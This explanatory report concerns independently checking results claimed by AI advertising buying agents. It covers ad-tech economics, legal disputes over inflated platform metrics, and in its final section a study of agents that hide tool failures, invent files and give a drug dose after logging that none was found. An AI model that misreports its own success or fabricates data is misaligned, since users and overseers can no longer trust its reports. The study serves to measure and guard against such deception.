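# Independent verification of results reported by AI advertising agents

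## How advertising is bought and reported, and what AI buying agents do

An AI buying agent is software that takes a goal and a budget from an advertiser, then chooses, buys and adjusts advertising without a person approving each step. The same software can also write the report on the campaign's results. Such a report is a self-report, meaning that it comes from the party whose work it measures. Sellers and intermediaries long assessed their own deliveries, and the advertising industry responded with auditors, accreditation, fraud detection, shared records and randomised tests. How well those checks work for a software buyer depends first on who handles the money and who counts the results.

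### One dollar on the open web

In advertising, the open web means the sites, apps and streaming channels that sell advertising space through independent intermediaries. They sell impressions, each of which is one recorded delivery of an advertisement to a screen or device. Impressions are usually priced by CPM, the price of one thousand impressions.

When an advertiser buys through an agency, the firm that plans and places its advertising, the agency takes a fee and puts the rest of the money into a buying platform (a "demand-side platform"), which is software that bids for impressions. A publisher, which owns the site or channel, connects its ad space to a selling platform (a "supply-side platform"). When a reader opens a page, the selling platform offers the empty slot, an exchange collects bids from several buying platforms, and the winner's ad loads. The trade journalist Rijo (2026)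 reports in *Explaining agentic AI* that these decisions must be made within 100 milliseconds. Often one company runs both the exchange and the selling platform.

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body for companies that advertise, has measured how advertising money is divided. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) uses matched logs from buying platforms and from companies that check ad quality. ANA ranked the participating advertisers by the share of their money that reached good impressions. For the top half in the first quarter of 2026, 6.6 cents of each dollar that entered a buying platform went to that platform, 3.4 cents to data charges, 4.3 cents to other buying-side costs, 12.8 cents to the selling platform and 72.9 cents to the publisher. These figures leave out agency and ad-serving fees, so publishers receive less than 72.9% of these advertisers'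 total spending.

Fiducia, which supplies the matching technology, reported in its *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) that transaction costs were 27.2% across the market in the second quarter. Only 45.1% of spending bought impressions that met the benchmark's conditions: a measurable, viewable ad, no detected fraud, and a site not made mainly to carry advertising. Advertisers could tell little from the CPM alone about whether they were in the better or worse half. In the first quarter, the better half paid a lower average CPM ($5.45 against $7.40), and ANA concluded that managing quality brings prices down. In the second quarter, the better half paid more ($7.90 against $6.55).

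Each party along the way keeps its own count, and each counts something different.

| Party | What it keeps of the dollar | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A fee | Planned and invoiced spending |
| Buying platform | A fee, plus charges for data | Bids, wins, prices paid, impressions |
| Exchange | A share, often merged with the selling platform's | Auctions, bids received, winning prices |
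| Selling platform | A share | Impressions sold, money owed to the publisher |
| Publisher | The remainder | Ads its own server delivered |
| Advertiser | Nothing; it pays | Orders and revenue in its own shop |

Two counts of the same ads can differ even when nobody misreports. For example, a buying platform may log an auction win for an ad that never loads because the reader has already left the page. The advertiser pays for everything but holds the fewest records of delivery, so it has to ask its suppliers for theirs. Of the 86 advertisers that had requested such logs for ANA's first-quarter benchmark, 66 had received access and permission to use them.

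### Platforms that sell the space and report the result

On Meta, Amazon or Google, one company fills most of the roles in that table. It owns the space, runs the auction, decides which users see which ads, and reports the results to the advertiser. Outside firms can measure only what the platform lets them. The advertiser still has its own sales records, but no intermediary has an independent log of the auction to compare with the platform's.

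Meta gives AI agents tools both for buying ads and for reporting how those ads performed. As of July 2026, Meta's documentation page *Ad creation and management* lists one tool that creates a campaign, another that activates it and starts the spending, and a third that is the main source of performance reports. An agent using these tools therefore gets its performance data from the company that sold it the ads.

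Amazon also supplies the agent. In *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*, Shields (2026) describes campaigns Amazon presented at its September 2026 conference, in which the advertiser supplies products, creative material and a budget, and Amazon's AI decides the rest and keeps adjusting it. Shields also reports that market observers advised caution about Amazon's claims because government authorities have made allegations about its auction practices.

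### From brief to final report

Koran's *Agentic advertising protocols and privacy* sorts the decisions in a campaign into planning, execution, measurement and optimisation. A buying agent can take on all four. For example, the owner of an online shop that sells only a $200 office chair might ask an agent to sell as many chairs as possible this month on a $100,000 budget. The agent works out which audiences and sites to try, asks sellers what ad space they have, places orders or bids, reads the results as they arrive, and moves money away from placements that seem to do badly. At the end of the month, it writes up the results for the owner.

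A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a way to operate other companies' software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard format that lets a model find and call the tools a system offers. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), which Yahoo, PubMatic, Scope3 and three other advertising technology firms launched in October 2025, defines a set of advertising tasks. It runs over MCP or Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents. The standards body IAB Tech Lab has a competing framework.

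A simple purchase through AdCP needs three calls. The shop's agent first uses `get_products` to describe in ordinary language what it is looking for, and the publisher's sales agent replies with what it has to offer. The shop's agent then uses `create_media_buy` to place an order that specifies dates and one or more line items. The publisher can hold the order until one of its own staff approves it, according to Prebid's *create media buy*, documentation from the community that maintains the reference software for publishers. Finally, the shop's agent uses `get_media_buy_delivery` to check on the campaign. Prebid's *get media buy delivery* lists impressions, spending and clicks among the figures returned, along with an optional window, such as 7 or 30 days, for counting conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants).

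All of these delivery figures come from the publisher's side, including when the seller sends them unprompted. In the default arrangement in Scope3's *reporting overview*, the sales agent pushes its delivery data to the buyer's platform, which uses the data to update its campaign figures. The shop's final report can therefore contain the seller's mistakes even if the buying agent copies the figures accurately, as well as any mistakes the agent makes in copying them.

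How much of this happens without a person varies. Rijo summarises a four-level scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. At the lowest level, the software recommends and a person decides. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless someone intervenes, and at the highest, it acts alone. Rijo placed nearly every advertising deployment up to August 2026 in the two lowest levels. Meta's tools fit that description, since they create campaigns in a paused state and the user's AI program asks for confirmation before activating them. Most products sold as agents therefore do not yet meet the definition of a buying agent given above, because a person still approves the important steps.

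### Who runs the agent

The firm that runs a buying agent, its operator, may be the advertiser, an agency or technology vendor acting for the advertiser, or the platform that sells the ads. In its *2026 Outlook Study* (2026), the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade association for online advertising, asked 161 buyers how they expected to obtain these tools. Ten percent planned to build them in-house, 29% to buy or license them, 20% to rely on outside partners or agencies, and 37% to mix these approaches. IAB offered no separate answer for agents that sellers run, such as Amazon's, although an advertiser who uses one hands the buying to the seller.

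An advertiser that runs its own agent has the strongest reason to want accurate reports, because it loses money if the advertising has no effect. But the marketing department that operates the agent may need good results to defend next year's budget.

An agency or vendor wants to keep its client, and it may also earn more from some buying routes than from others. Craig Tuck of Ozone, a company that sells publishers' advertising space, told Digiday that he had "no doubt" some intermediaries would use agents to obscure what they do and profit from it. Digiday's *The case for and against agentic media buying* also reports the views of three executives, any of whom may be right, but whose views each suit their own company. John Wren, who heads the agency group Omnicom, wants agents to reduce the "toll" that technology intermediaries take. Jeff Green, who runs one of those intermediaries, The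 Trade Desk, told analysts that agentic buying works only at the scale of the open marketplace. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works for publishers, expects agents to push more of the money towards publishers.

The conflict of interest is clearest when the seller runs the agent, because the advertiser's spending is the seller's revenue. The seller has some reason to produce real sales, since a disappointed advertiser may leave. But it earns more when the agent spends more, and a flattering report helps it win the next budget. MediaPost's *Programmatic Is NOT Agentic* (2026), a trade-press commentary, asks whether platforms that keep a large part of the advertiser's money can be the agents an advertiser would want. The concern is stronger for reporting than for buying, since the advertiser can at least see that the money was spent.

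### Adoption by late 2026

Adoption figures need careful reading because vendors call quite different products "agents". *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the definition used by the marketing software company Klaviyo, which includes human sign-off, with the one in Amazon's guide, which leaves it out.

IAB found that 96% of the 205 US buyers it surveyed around the turn of the year knew of agentic buying. Among the 161 who answered the question about uses, 93% already used agents to analyse performance or thought they probably would, and 82% said the same of allocating budgets. The figure fell to 57% for carrying out programmatic deals and to 45% for negotiating deals directly with sellers. These percentages combine current use with intention, so they overstate use at the time, but they still show that buyers are more willing to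 have agents analyse a campaign's performance than make deals. An agent that analyses a campaign bought by people starts to grade its own work once it also moves the budget.

Other surveys show the same reluctance to give up the final decision. *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 90% of marketers surveyed by the buying platform StackAdapt were comfortable with AI suggestions, but only 50% with AI autonomy. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries by DoubleVerify, which sells ad measurement and AI bidding. Use of third-party AI bidding had risen from 42% to 50% in a year, but the time marketers spent adjusting campaigns by hand had fallen by only 14 minutes a week, to just under ten hours. Both companies sell the kind of product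 they asked about, so their low figures are more believable than their high ones.

*What happened to agentic media buying?* (Treffiletti, 2026) lists several autonomous campaigns, including one that the agency Butler/Till and PubMatic ran from a plain-language brief without anyone touching a line item. NBCUniversal and two partners also used agents to automate part of the sale of advertising around American football playoffs. But in May 2026 Bannister told Digiday that "there's very little money being transacted", and he put the budgets in Raptive's own trials "in the dollars".

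The pace, or at least the publicity, seems to have slowed since then. Treffiletti found in July that conference panels and announcements had gone quiet while live buying continued, and MediaPost, which first ran his column, blamed the slowdown on a backroom debate about standards. In October, IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) described an industry more occupied with experiments and efficiency than with full autonomy, and still at an early stage in premium video. According to MediaPost's *IAB Revises Ad Forecast, Shows Growth For Most Media* (2026), IAB's September update found that worry about understanding agentic AI had settled since January. Buyers may have learned more about agents, or they may feel less urgency.

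Expectations for agentic buying are still high. Rijo (2026) reports in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing* that 58% of the 50 European advertising businesses IAB Europe surveyed expected agentic buying to reach operational use or scale within a year, though very few had it running. With so small a sample, this is only a rough indication of sentiment. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts that by 2028 more than 70% of world advertising spending will pass through self-serve platforms on which AI materially influences buying, cost and outcomes. This covers far more than buying agents, since it includes campaigns that people set up by hand on such platforms. If the forecast is right, most spending will go through companies that hold the records and report on their own sales, so Gartner analyst Eric Schmitt advises marketing chiefs to seek independent evidence of their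 returns.

### Four claims in one report

At the end of the month, the chair shop's agent reports that it spent the whole $100,000 and bought 10 million impressions at a CPM of $10, a round figure somewhat above the averages in ANA's benchmark. It credits the advertising with 2,000 sales at $200 each, or $400,000 of revenue. The return on ad spend (ROAS), which is credited revenue divided by advertising cost, is therefore 4.

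The figures agree with one another, as they would in a competent forgery. To check them against the world, the owner has to separate four claims that the single number 4 runs together:

1. Delivery: sellers delivered 10 million impressions, and the shop paid $10 per thousand. The evidence lies in invoices and in the logs of the buying platform, the selling platform and the publisher.
2. Exposure: real people had a chance to see the ads. A delivery log cannot settle this, because a server records an impression in much the same way whether a shopper, a bot or an empty room is at the other end.
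3. Attributed sales: 2,000 orders took place, and each followed an ad. The shop's order book can confirm the orders. The link to an ad depends on attribution, a rule that credits a sale to an advertisement the buyer saw or clicked earlier, and a longer window generally credits more sales.
4. Causation: the ads brought about those sales. Here the owner needs the incremental effect, meaning the sales that would not have happened without the advertising, and no log contains it. Estimating it takes a comparison with similar people who did not see the ads.

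Proving one claim does not prove the next. Publishers may have delivered every impression, but many of them to bots. Or real people may have seen the ads and 2,000 of them may have bought a chair, but many of those buyers had already chosen it and would have bought it anyway.

Whether the shop made money depends on how many of the sales the ads caused. Suppose it keeps $80 from each $200 chair after paying for the chair. If the ads caused all 2,000 sales, they brought in $160,000 and cost $100,000, so the shop gained $60,000. The shop breaks even at 1,250 caused sales (1,250 × $80 = $100,000). If the ads caused only 1,000, the shop lost $20,000, and the agent would still report a ROAS of 4.

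## Error, selective definition and deliberate inflation in advertising metrics

The chair shop's agent reported 2,000 credited sales and a ROAS of 4. Suppose the owner checks the order book using the crediting rule the agent was supposed to follow, and finds 1,500 sales and a ROAS of 3. The agent's figures were a third too high, but the owner does not yet know why.

The agent may have made a mistake, such as loading one week's orders twice. It may have used a selective definition, meaning a way of counting that somebody chose because it makes the results look better. If the owner assumed that the agent credits sales within 7 days of an ad but it credits sales within 30, then 2,000 is a correct count for a longer period than the owner had in mind. Or the agent may have knowingly misstated the figure, writing 2,000 when its own records showed 1,500 because the higher number would protect its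 budget.

A report is false if it claims more success than the record of what happened supports, whatever the cause. It is also inflated if its author had the correct information and misstated it in pursuit of a goal, so an honest mistake makes a report false but not inflated. Selective definitions are harder to classify. If the agent states its 30-day rule plainly, the report is not false, though it may still mislead a hurried reader. If the agent hides the rule or labels the number as something else, the report is false because the record doesn't support what the reader takes the number to mean. Whether it is also inflated depends on whether the agent knew how people would read it.

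A mistake can also become a knowing misstatement if someone discovers it and keeps publishing the number. Much of the litigation over advertising metrics is about when the error was discovered.

### Facebook's average watch time

For about 18 months up to September 2016, Facebook gave video advertisers an exaggerated figure for how long people watched their ads. LLE One, a marketing firm that sued on behalf of other advertisers, described the faulty formula in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval and to Direct Notice of Settlement* (2019). Facebook divided the total time people spent watching by the number of views that lasted three seconds or more, so shorter views added to the total time but not to the number of views.

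Suppose 1,000 people start a video, 400 leave after 1 second and 600 watch for 10 seconds. They watch for 400 + 6,000 = 6,400 seconds in total, so the true average is 6,400 / 1,000 = 6.4 seconds. Facebook's formula gives 6,400 / 600 = 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high and longer than anyone watched.

If *s* is the share of viewers who stay at least three seconds, the reported average is the true average divided by *s*. Here *s* is 0.6, so the reported average is about 1.67 times the true one. The exaggeration depends only on the share of viewers who left early, not on how long people watched, so it was greatest for the ads that lost the largest share of viewers in the first three seconds.

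This could reverse a comparison between two ads. If 900 of 1,000 people leave a second video after 1 second and 100 watch for 10, its true average is 1.9 seconds, but the formula gives 19. An advertiser who trusted Facebook's figures would have preferred this video to the one with a reported 10.7 seconds, although people watched it for less than a third as long on average. A buying agent told to maximise watch time would also have moved the budget to the second video.

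The parties never agreed on how large the error was. *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Facebook told an ad-buying agency in 2016 that the formula had raised average viewing times by 60–80%. After reviewing about 80,000 pages of internal records, the plaintiffs alleged that the inflation was 150–900%. By the ratio above, Facebook's range implies that 56–63% of viewers stayed for three seconds, and the plaintiffs' range implies 10–40%. Both ranges could be correct for different ads. The plaintiffs later said the figures were wrong by "several orders of magnitude", which contradicts their own numbers, because a 900% inflation is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

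The two sides also disagreed about what Facebook knew. The plaintiffs said the records showed that it had known of the problem since January 2015, and they accused it of "reckless indifference toward the accuracy of its metrics". Facebook denied hiding the error and said it told customers when it discovered it. The plaintiffs' January date is hard to reconcile with their own settlement papers, which say the faulty calculation began in February 2015. Recklessness is also a weaker charge than knowing misstatement, because it can apply to a company that did not know its number was wrong because it had not checked.

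Facebook's main defence was that the error had led to no overcharge, because it did not set prices by watch time. It added that some advertisers had never looked at the watch-time figure. LLE One replied that advertisers will pay more for ads they believe people watch for longer. That reply has some force in an auction, where one advertiser's price depends on what others bid. If the false average led enough bidders to raise their bids, even an advertiser who never saw it could have paid more. But proving this and estimating the amount would have been difficult.

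The two sides settled in 2019 for $40 million, though the plaintiffs thought they might win $100–200 million at trial. Facebook still called the suit meritless, according to MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics* (2019). The case ended in June 2020 with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020), which kept the word "Proposed" from the lawyers' draft. No court ruled on whether Facebook had committed fraud.

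The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $12 million of the fund. After that and other costs, about $27 million would remain for some 1.35 million advertisers, an average of roughly $20 each, with larger spenders receiving more. The lawyers had questioned 11 Facebook employees under oath, inspected the company's source code three times, hired eight experts and consultants, and worked about 11,690 hours to investigate a division by the wrong number. Facebook held the records of total viewing time and the count of all views, which would have allowed anyone to find the error in minutes.

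### Potential Reach and the difference between accounts and people

The dispute over Potential Reach is about a definition. Potential Reach is an estimate that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, shows advertisers while they set up a campaign, before they buy anything. Meta described it as an estimate of how many people an ad could reach, but it was an estimate of how many accounts. The two differ because some people have several accounts, some businesses and clubs have their own, and people and bots create fake ones.

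Advertisers sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2018. According to MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*, the first complaint drew on a report in which the Video Advertising Bureau, an industry organisation, said that Facebook's audience estimates exceeded the population in every US state. The lead plaintiffs are now DZ Reserve, an online retailer that spent over $1 million on Meta's ads before it closed, and Cain Maxwell, who spent about $379 advertising a shop for firearm mounts. They say the inflated estimates led them to buy more ads and pay more for them.

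Estimates of the gap vary widely. The plaintiffs' statistician put it at at least 33% for the default audience that every advertiser sees first, and at least 10% once an advertiser has chosen whom to target. Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, gives a much larger range of 200–400% in *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, citing public research and the plaintiffs' own analysis. The statistician's figures are minimums, so they do not strictly contradict the firm's range, but they are the ones the plaintiffs put forward as expert evidence. The 10% figure matters more than the 33%, because only 1.2% of US ads had an estimate near the default.

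Judges have disagreed about whether a gap of 10% makes the label false. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether millions of advertisers could sue together. Two of the three judges held that they could, because Meta had told them all the same thing, that the number counted people. On this view, the alleged misrepresentation is that Meta presented a count of accounts as a count of people, whatever the gap in a particular campaign. Judge Danielle Forrest dissented, reasoning that accounts are a reasonable stand-in for people as long as the two numbers stay close. She concluded that calling the estimate one of "people" misleads only where the gap is significant, and that the gap differs from campaign to campaign.

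The majority's approach is easier to apply, since it only requires checking whether the label matches what was counted. Judge Forrest's is closer to what advertisers care about, since nobody loses money because a label is wrong by 0.1%. But her test requires someone to measure the gap between the label and what was counted, and only Meta has the records to do that well.

Meta argues that it always presented Potential Reach as an estimate and improved it over time. It worked to remove fake and duplicate accounts. From September 2017 it told advertisers that the estimates were not designed to match census figures, and from June 2020 it said that they depended partly on how many accounts each person used. The majority found that Meta did not clearly state in any of these notices that the number measured accounts. Judge Forrest pointed out that Meta does not charge by Potential Reach and does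 not include it in the results it shows advertisers after a campaign.

The plaintiffs also allege that senior executives knew for years that the metric was inflated and took steps to cover up the problem. Cohen Milstein says internal documents show this. If a jury agrees, the case will be one of knowing misstatement rather than selective definition. No jury has heard it yet. The appeals court decided only that the advertisers could sue for damages as a group, and it expressly left for trial whether the difference between people and accounts was material.

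Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing in its *Petition for Certiorari* (2024) that the appeals court had ignored differences among the advertisers. The Supreme Court declined in January 2025, and the trial court set a jury trial for October 14 of that year. In August 2025, Meta invoked a clause in its terms to request private arbitration of claims by advertisers who had bought ads between May 2018 and October 2021. Judge James Donato cancelled the trial date eight days before the trial was due to start. Cohen Milstein attributes this to an appeal by Meta, but the judge's stated reason, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025), was that the federal government's funding had lapsed and he doubted that a jury trial could be sustained.

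In that order, dated December 2, 2025, Judge Donato refused arbitration because Meta had litigated for seven years and mentioned arbitration only once. Meta appealed, and both sides have filed their arguments. When MediaPost reported on the advertisers' filing in 2026, the appeals court had not yet set a hearing date. According to the advertisers' lawyers, a win for Meta would send the vast majority of the class into individual arbitration. Few advertisers who spent $379 would pursue a claim alone.

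### Shops ads and what counts as revenue

The definition of return on ad spend (ROAS) is open to dispute because "revenue" can mean what the customer paid or what the merchant received. In August 2025 Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, brought a whistleblower complaint to a London employment tribunal about Shops ads, which let people buy products without leaving Facebook or Instagram. According to the trade site PPC Land, he alleged that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue from these ads. He said Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that this had made ROAS 17–19% too high.

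Suppose each of the chair shop's 2,000 sales includes $200 for the chair and $36 in shipping and tax. Counting everything the customers pay gives $472,000 and a ROAS of 4.72, 18% above the agent's figure of 4. The shop is no better off, because the extra money goes to the carrier and the tax office.

A ROAS of 4.72 is misleading when an advertiser compares it with a figure that leaves out the charges, though it would do little harm if every seller counted the same way and said so. AdExchanger's *Meta's Latest Whistleblower Report; It's QVC, But A Nightmare Dystopia* (2025) reports the claim that Meta's ads other than Shops ads, and those of Google and Amazon, excluded taxes and fees. According to Purkayastha, Shops ads did no better than Meta's ordinary ads once Meta removed the charges, and the advertisers' dashboard did not disclose the difference. A buying agent that moved money towards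 the highest ROAS would have favoured Shops ads because of how Meta calculated it.

He also alleged that Meta had subsidised bids for Shops ads by as much as 100%, so that they won more auctions. Even accurate results from subsidised ads may be a poor guide to how the same ads would perform without the subsidy.

The motive he describes was partly internal. The Shops ads team had a performance target, and he said the team beat it only because of the extra charges. If so, the team also overstated its results to its own managers. He says he raised the matter repeatedly between 2022 and 2024. If that is true, people at Meta knew about the definition long before the complaint, and continued silence towards advertisers would be hard to call a mistake.

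In Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'*, Meta said that allegations about the integrity of its advertising practices "are without merit". In the same article, Andrew Hughes of the marketing firm Louder explained that a shop's software might pass tax and shipping to Meta automatically. That suggests a more innocent origin for the extra charges, though Hughes still thought the decision to include them lay mainly with Meta.

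Purkayastha asked for his job back while the case continued. Judge Adkin dismissed that request on August 20, 2025, in a single sentence without reasons (*Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others*, Employment Tribunals, 2025). The ruling therefore contains almost no information for advertisers about ROAS. Mumbrella reported that the main case was going ahead, but that case concerns how Meta treated an employee, so even a final judgment may not settle the advertising question.

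### Suspicion of the buyer's own agent

Meta was the seller in all these cases, but Uber, the ride-hailing company, had a dispute with the agency that bought its advertising. From 2014 to early 2017, Uber used Fetch, a mobile advertising agency owned by the Japanese group Dentsu, to buy ads that encouraged people to install its app. Fetch bought the ads through many smaller ad networks. A network earned credit for an install if its records showed that the user had recently clicked one of its ads. It could therefore gain by reporting clicks that never happened, because some of the people it named would install Uber's app anyway.

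Uber sued Fetch in September 2017 and asked for at least $40 million. Uber said it became suspicious after people complained about its ads on Breitbart, where it had told Fetch not to advertise. When Uber paused the campaign, total installs did not fall noticeably. Installs credited to ads fell, and installs credited to no ad rose by almost the same number. This was a single pause without a comparison group, but the result is hard to explain if the ads were bringing in most of the users credited to them.

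Fetch called the claims unsubstantiated and said Uber wanted to distract from its failure to pay suppliers. Uber withdrew the federal suit that December and sued five of the ad networks in a California state court in 2019.

The networks may have deceived Fetch too. In that case, Fetch passed on their false figures by mistake, as a buying agent also can. But an agency whose income rises with its client's spending has little reason to check good results closely.

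Phunware, one of the companies that supplied Uber's ads, sued Uber first over about $3 million in unpaid invoices. Uber countersued, alleging that Phunware had invented clicks and falsified reports of where the ads had run. Phunware denied the allegations but agreed in October 2020 to pay Uber $6 million to settle, so no court decided whether they were true. Phunware presumably doubted it would win, though companies also settle to avoid the cost of further litigation.

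Agencies can mislead their clients even when all their counts are accurate. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) hired the firm K2 Intelligence to investigate how agencies buy advertising. K2 interviewed about 150 people in confidence and reported in June 2016 that media owners were paying agencies rebates, often without the advertisers' knowledge. Cash rebates ranged from 1.67% to about 20% of spending. Other rebates came as free advertising space or as fees for consulting work of little value. K2 also described agencies that bought space for themselves and resold it to clients at markups of roughly 30% to 90%.

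Suppose an agency runs the chair shop's agent, and a publisher pays the agency a 10% rebate on the shop's $100,000 of spending. The report can truthfully list $100,000 of spending, 10 million impressions and 2,000 credited sales. It omits the $10,000 rebate, which may have led the agency to set up the software to favour that publisher. The agency has defined "cost" selectively, as the amount on the invoice. To find the rebate, the owner would need to see the agency's contracts with sellers, because checking the delivery figures would not reveal it.

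The agencies' trade association, the 4A's, objected that K2's evidence was anonymous and one-sided. This is partly fair. K2 named no agency, so none could respond, and 150 interviews cannot show how common the practice was. They are better evidence that it existed, since many of the interviewees worked in media buying. K2's report was not a legal finding. In 2018, the ANA told its members that the FBI was investigating media buying and wanted their cooperation.

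### How distrust grew

K2's report and Facebook's admission about watch time came within four months of each other in 2016. Meyer's account of 2017 shows the pressure increasing quickly. Early that year Facebook agreed to let the Media Rating Council, a US body that audits audience measurement, examine its metrics, and began showing advertisers analysis from outside measurement firms. In May it issued refunds after admitting that it had counted some attempts to resize a video ad as clicks. In September analysts accused it of overstating the reach of its ads, and Uber sued Fetch.

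Facebook refunded advertisers for wrongly counted clicks but offered no compensation for incorrect watch-time figures, on the ground that these had not affected bills. However, an advertiser can waste a whole budget by relying on a figure that does not affect its bill.

People who had bought no ads may also have relied on the watch-time figures. Some observers blamed the figures for many news organisations' decision to replace writers with video producers, whom they later dismissed too. *Facebook Will Pay $40 Million to Settle Advertiser Lawsuits* (Morris, 2019) treats those job losses as part of the harm caused by the error. That is more than the evidence supports, since publishers could have had other reasons to expect growth in video.

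The complaint about Shops ads still struck some people in the business as new, though similar problems had been coming to light since the watch-time admission nine years earlier. Stephen Wright of the consultancy TrinityP3 told Mumbrella that it was "one of the first cracks in the wall" around platforms that control their own data. Outside audits and measurement had been introduced by then, but the Shops ads allegations came from an insider.

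### Whether intent matters

The cause of a false report makes little difference to money already spent. If the chair shop doubles its budget because the agent reported 2,000 credited sales when the correct number was 1,500, it loses the same amount whether the agent made a mistake or lied.

What the owner should do next depends on why the figure is misleading. A mistake in a formula can be corrected, sometimes even for past months. For example, multiplying Facebook's 10.7 seconds by the 60% of viewers who stayed gives the true 6.4. If the definition was selective, the owner can ask for the underlying counts and apply a different rule. After a knowing misstatement, those counts are suspect too, because they come from the party that misstated the total. Unlike a faulty formula, that party can also learn which figures the owner checks and falsify the others.

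Learning that an error was innocent should only partly reassure an advertiser. A seller's staff will probably notice quickly if a number makes their product look worse than it is, but they have much less reason to question one that makes it look better. Honest mistakes that last for 18 months are therefore more likely to favor the seller. The lawsuits cannot prove this, since advertisers do not sue over results that were too low. But this likely bias is a good reason to check figures even from a party nobody suspects of lying.

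Intent matters more in law, at least in fraud. The Ninth Circuit lists five elements of a fraud claim in California: a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, intent to make someone rely on it, justified reliance, and resulting damage. A claim based on a mistake fails because the seller didn't know the statement was false, but a claim over a selective definition can succeed if the advertiser shows that the seller knew its label was wrong. The advertiser must prove damage even if the seller lied, which is why Facebook insisted that its watch-time error had not affected prices.

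Other claims do not depend on the seller's state of mind. LLE One also sued for breach of contract and under California's Unfair Competition Law, and both claims survived Facebook's attempts to have them dismissed. A contract claim depends on what the seller promised and whether it delivered, so the contract's wording matters a great deal. In May 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta agreements ambiguous, judge lets ad-pricing suit proceed* (2026), a federal judge allowed a fitness company's claims over Meta's auction pricing to go forward because the company had plausibly alleged that Meta's terms were ambiguous.

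Under the ordinary law of agency, someone who buys on a client's behalf owes the client more than a seller does, and may not keep a secret payment made by the seller without the client's consent. An advertiser who discovers a hidden rebate may therefore have a claim even if every figure in the agency's report was correct, although a contract that permits rebates can remove it.

If software inflated a report by itself, fraud would be the hardest of these claims to bring, because the operator might truthfully say that nobody at the firm knew. The advertiser would not have to prove what anyone knew under a contract in which the operator promises accurate figures, defines each one and agrees to hand over the underlying counts.

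## False reports by AI agents: definition and evidence

In the disputes over Facebook's metrics and Uber's ads, lawyers could search the emails of the companies accused of misreporting and question their staff under oath about what they knew. An AI agent leaves logs, but these do not establish what it intended. Researchers who want to count false reports by AI agents therefore need a test that does not require proof of intent.

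### Success in the report and success in the record

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, proposed such a test. A user gives an agent a goal, *g*. The agent's work produces a trajectory, *τ*, which is the complete and truthful history of its actions, the responses it received and the state of the systems it worked on. At the end the agent writes a final report, *R*, and the user sees only that. A function Φ judges whether the agent met the goal, returning 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can take either the report or the trajectory as its evidence. The report is deceptive when

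Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since both sides are 0 or 1, this happens in only one case: the report indicates success and the trajectory shows failure.

Suppose the chair shop's owner asked for at least 1,800 sales. The agent reports 2,000, so Φ(*R*, *g*) = 1. The order book shows 1,500, so Φ(*τ*, *g*) = 0, and the report fails the test. If the target had been 1,400, both values would be 1 and the same exaggerated report would pass. If Φ returned the number of sales instead of a yes or no, the test would catch the exaggeration whatever the target was, because 2,000 exceeds 1,500.

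The inequality does not depend on what the agent knew or wanted, so it holds both for an agent that loaded one week's orders twice and for one that wrote 2,000 to protect its budget. Guo and colleagues call all such cases "agentic upward deception", a name taken from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. But their test only identifies false reports, and some of those will be honest mistakes.

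The definition is also harder to apply than it looks, because it assumes that the trajectory is accurate. A real log contains only the agent's actions and the data it received from other systems. If a publisher overstates what it delivered, the agent's log and report will contain the same wrong number.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and designed each so that the obvious approach would fail. In some, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but the researchers had disabled the file reader, supplied a file that did not contain the answer, or placed a readable file with a similar name next to an unreadable one. In others, the agent had to download a document and usually then use it, but it had no download tool or the document did not exist. The agent could always report what had gone wrong, and the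 instructions never encouraged it to hide anything.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working file reader | Answered without disclosing the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacked the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Similar file next to an unreadable one | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
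| No download tool | Did not disclose the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| No download tool | Passed off an invented file as the document | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| Document did not exist | Did not disclose the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| Document did not exist | Passed off an invented file as the document | 45.0% | 0–70% |

The scoring was lenient, counting an agent that invented a document as honest if it hinted anywhere that the content was synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, so it scored zero for dishonesty when the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's specific work against deception in that model. But GPT-5 answered without disclosure in 62.5% of the tasks with no working file reader, so that work did not carry over to every kind of failure.

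Some of the logs come close to showing that the agent knew its report was false. In one case, an agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

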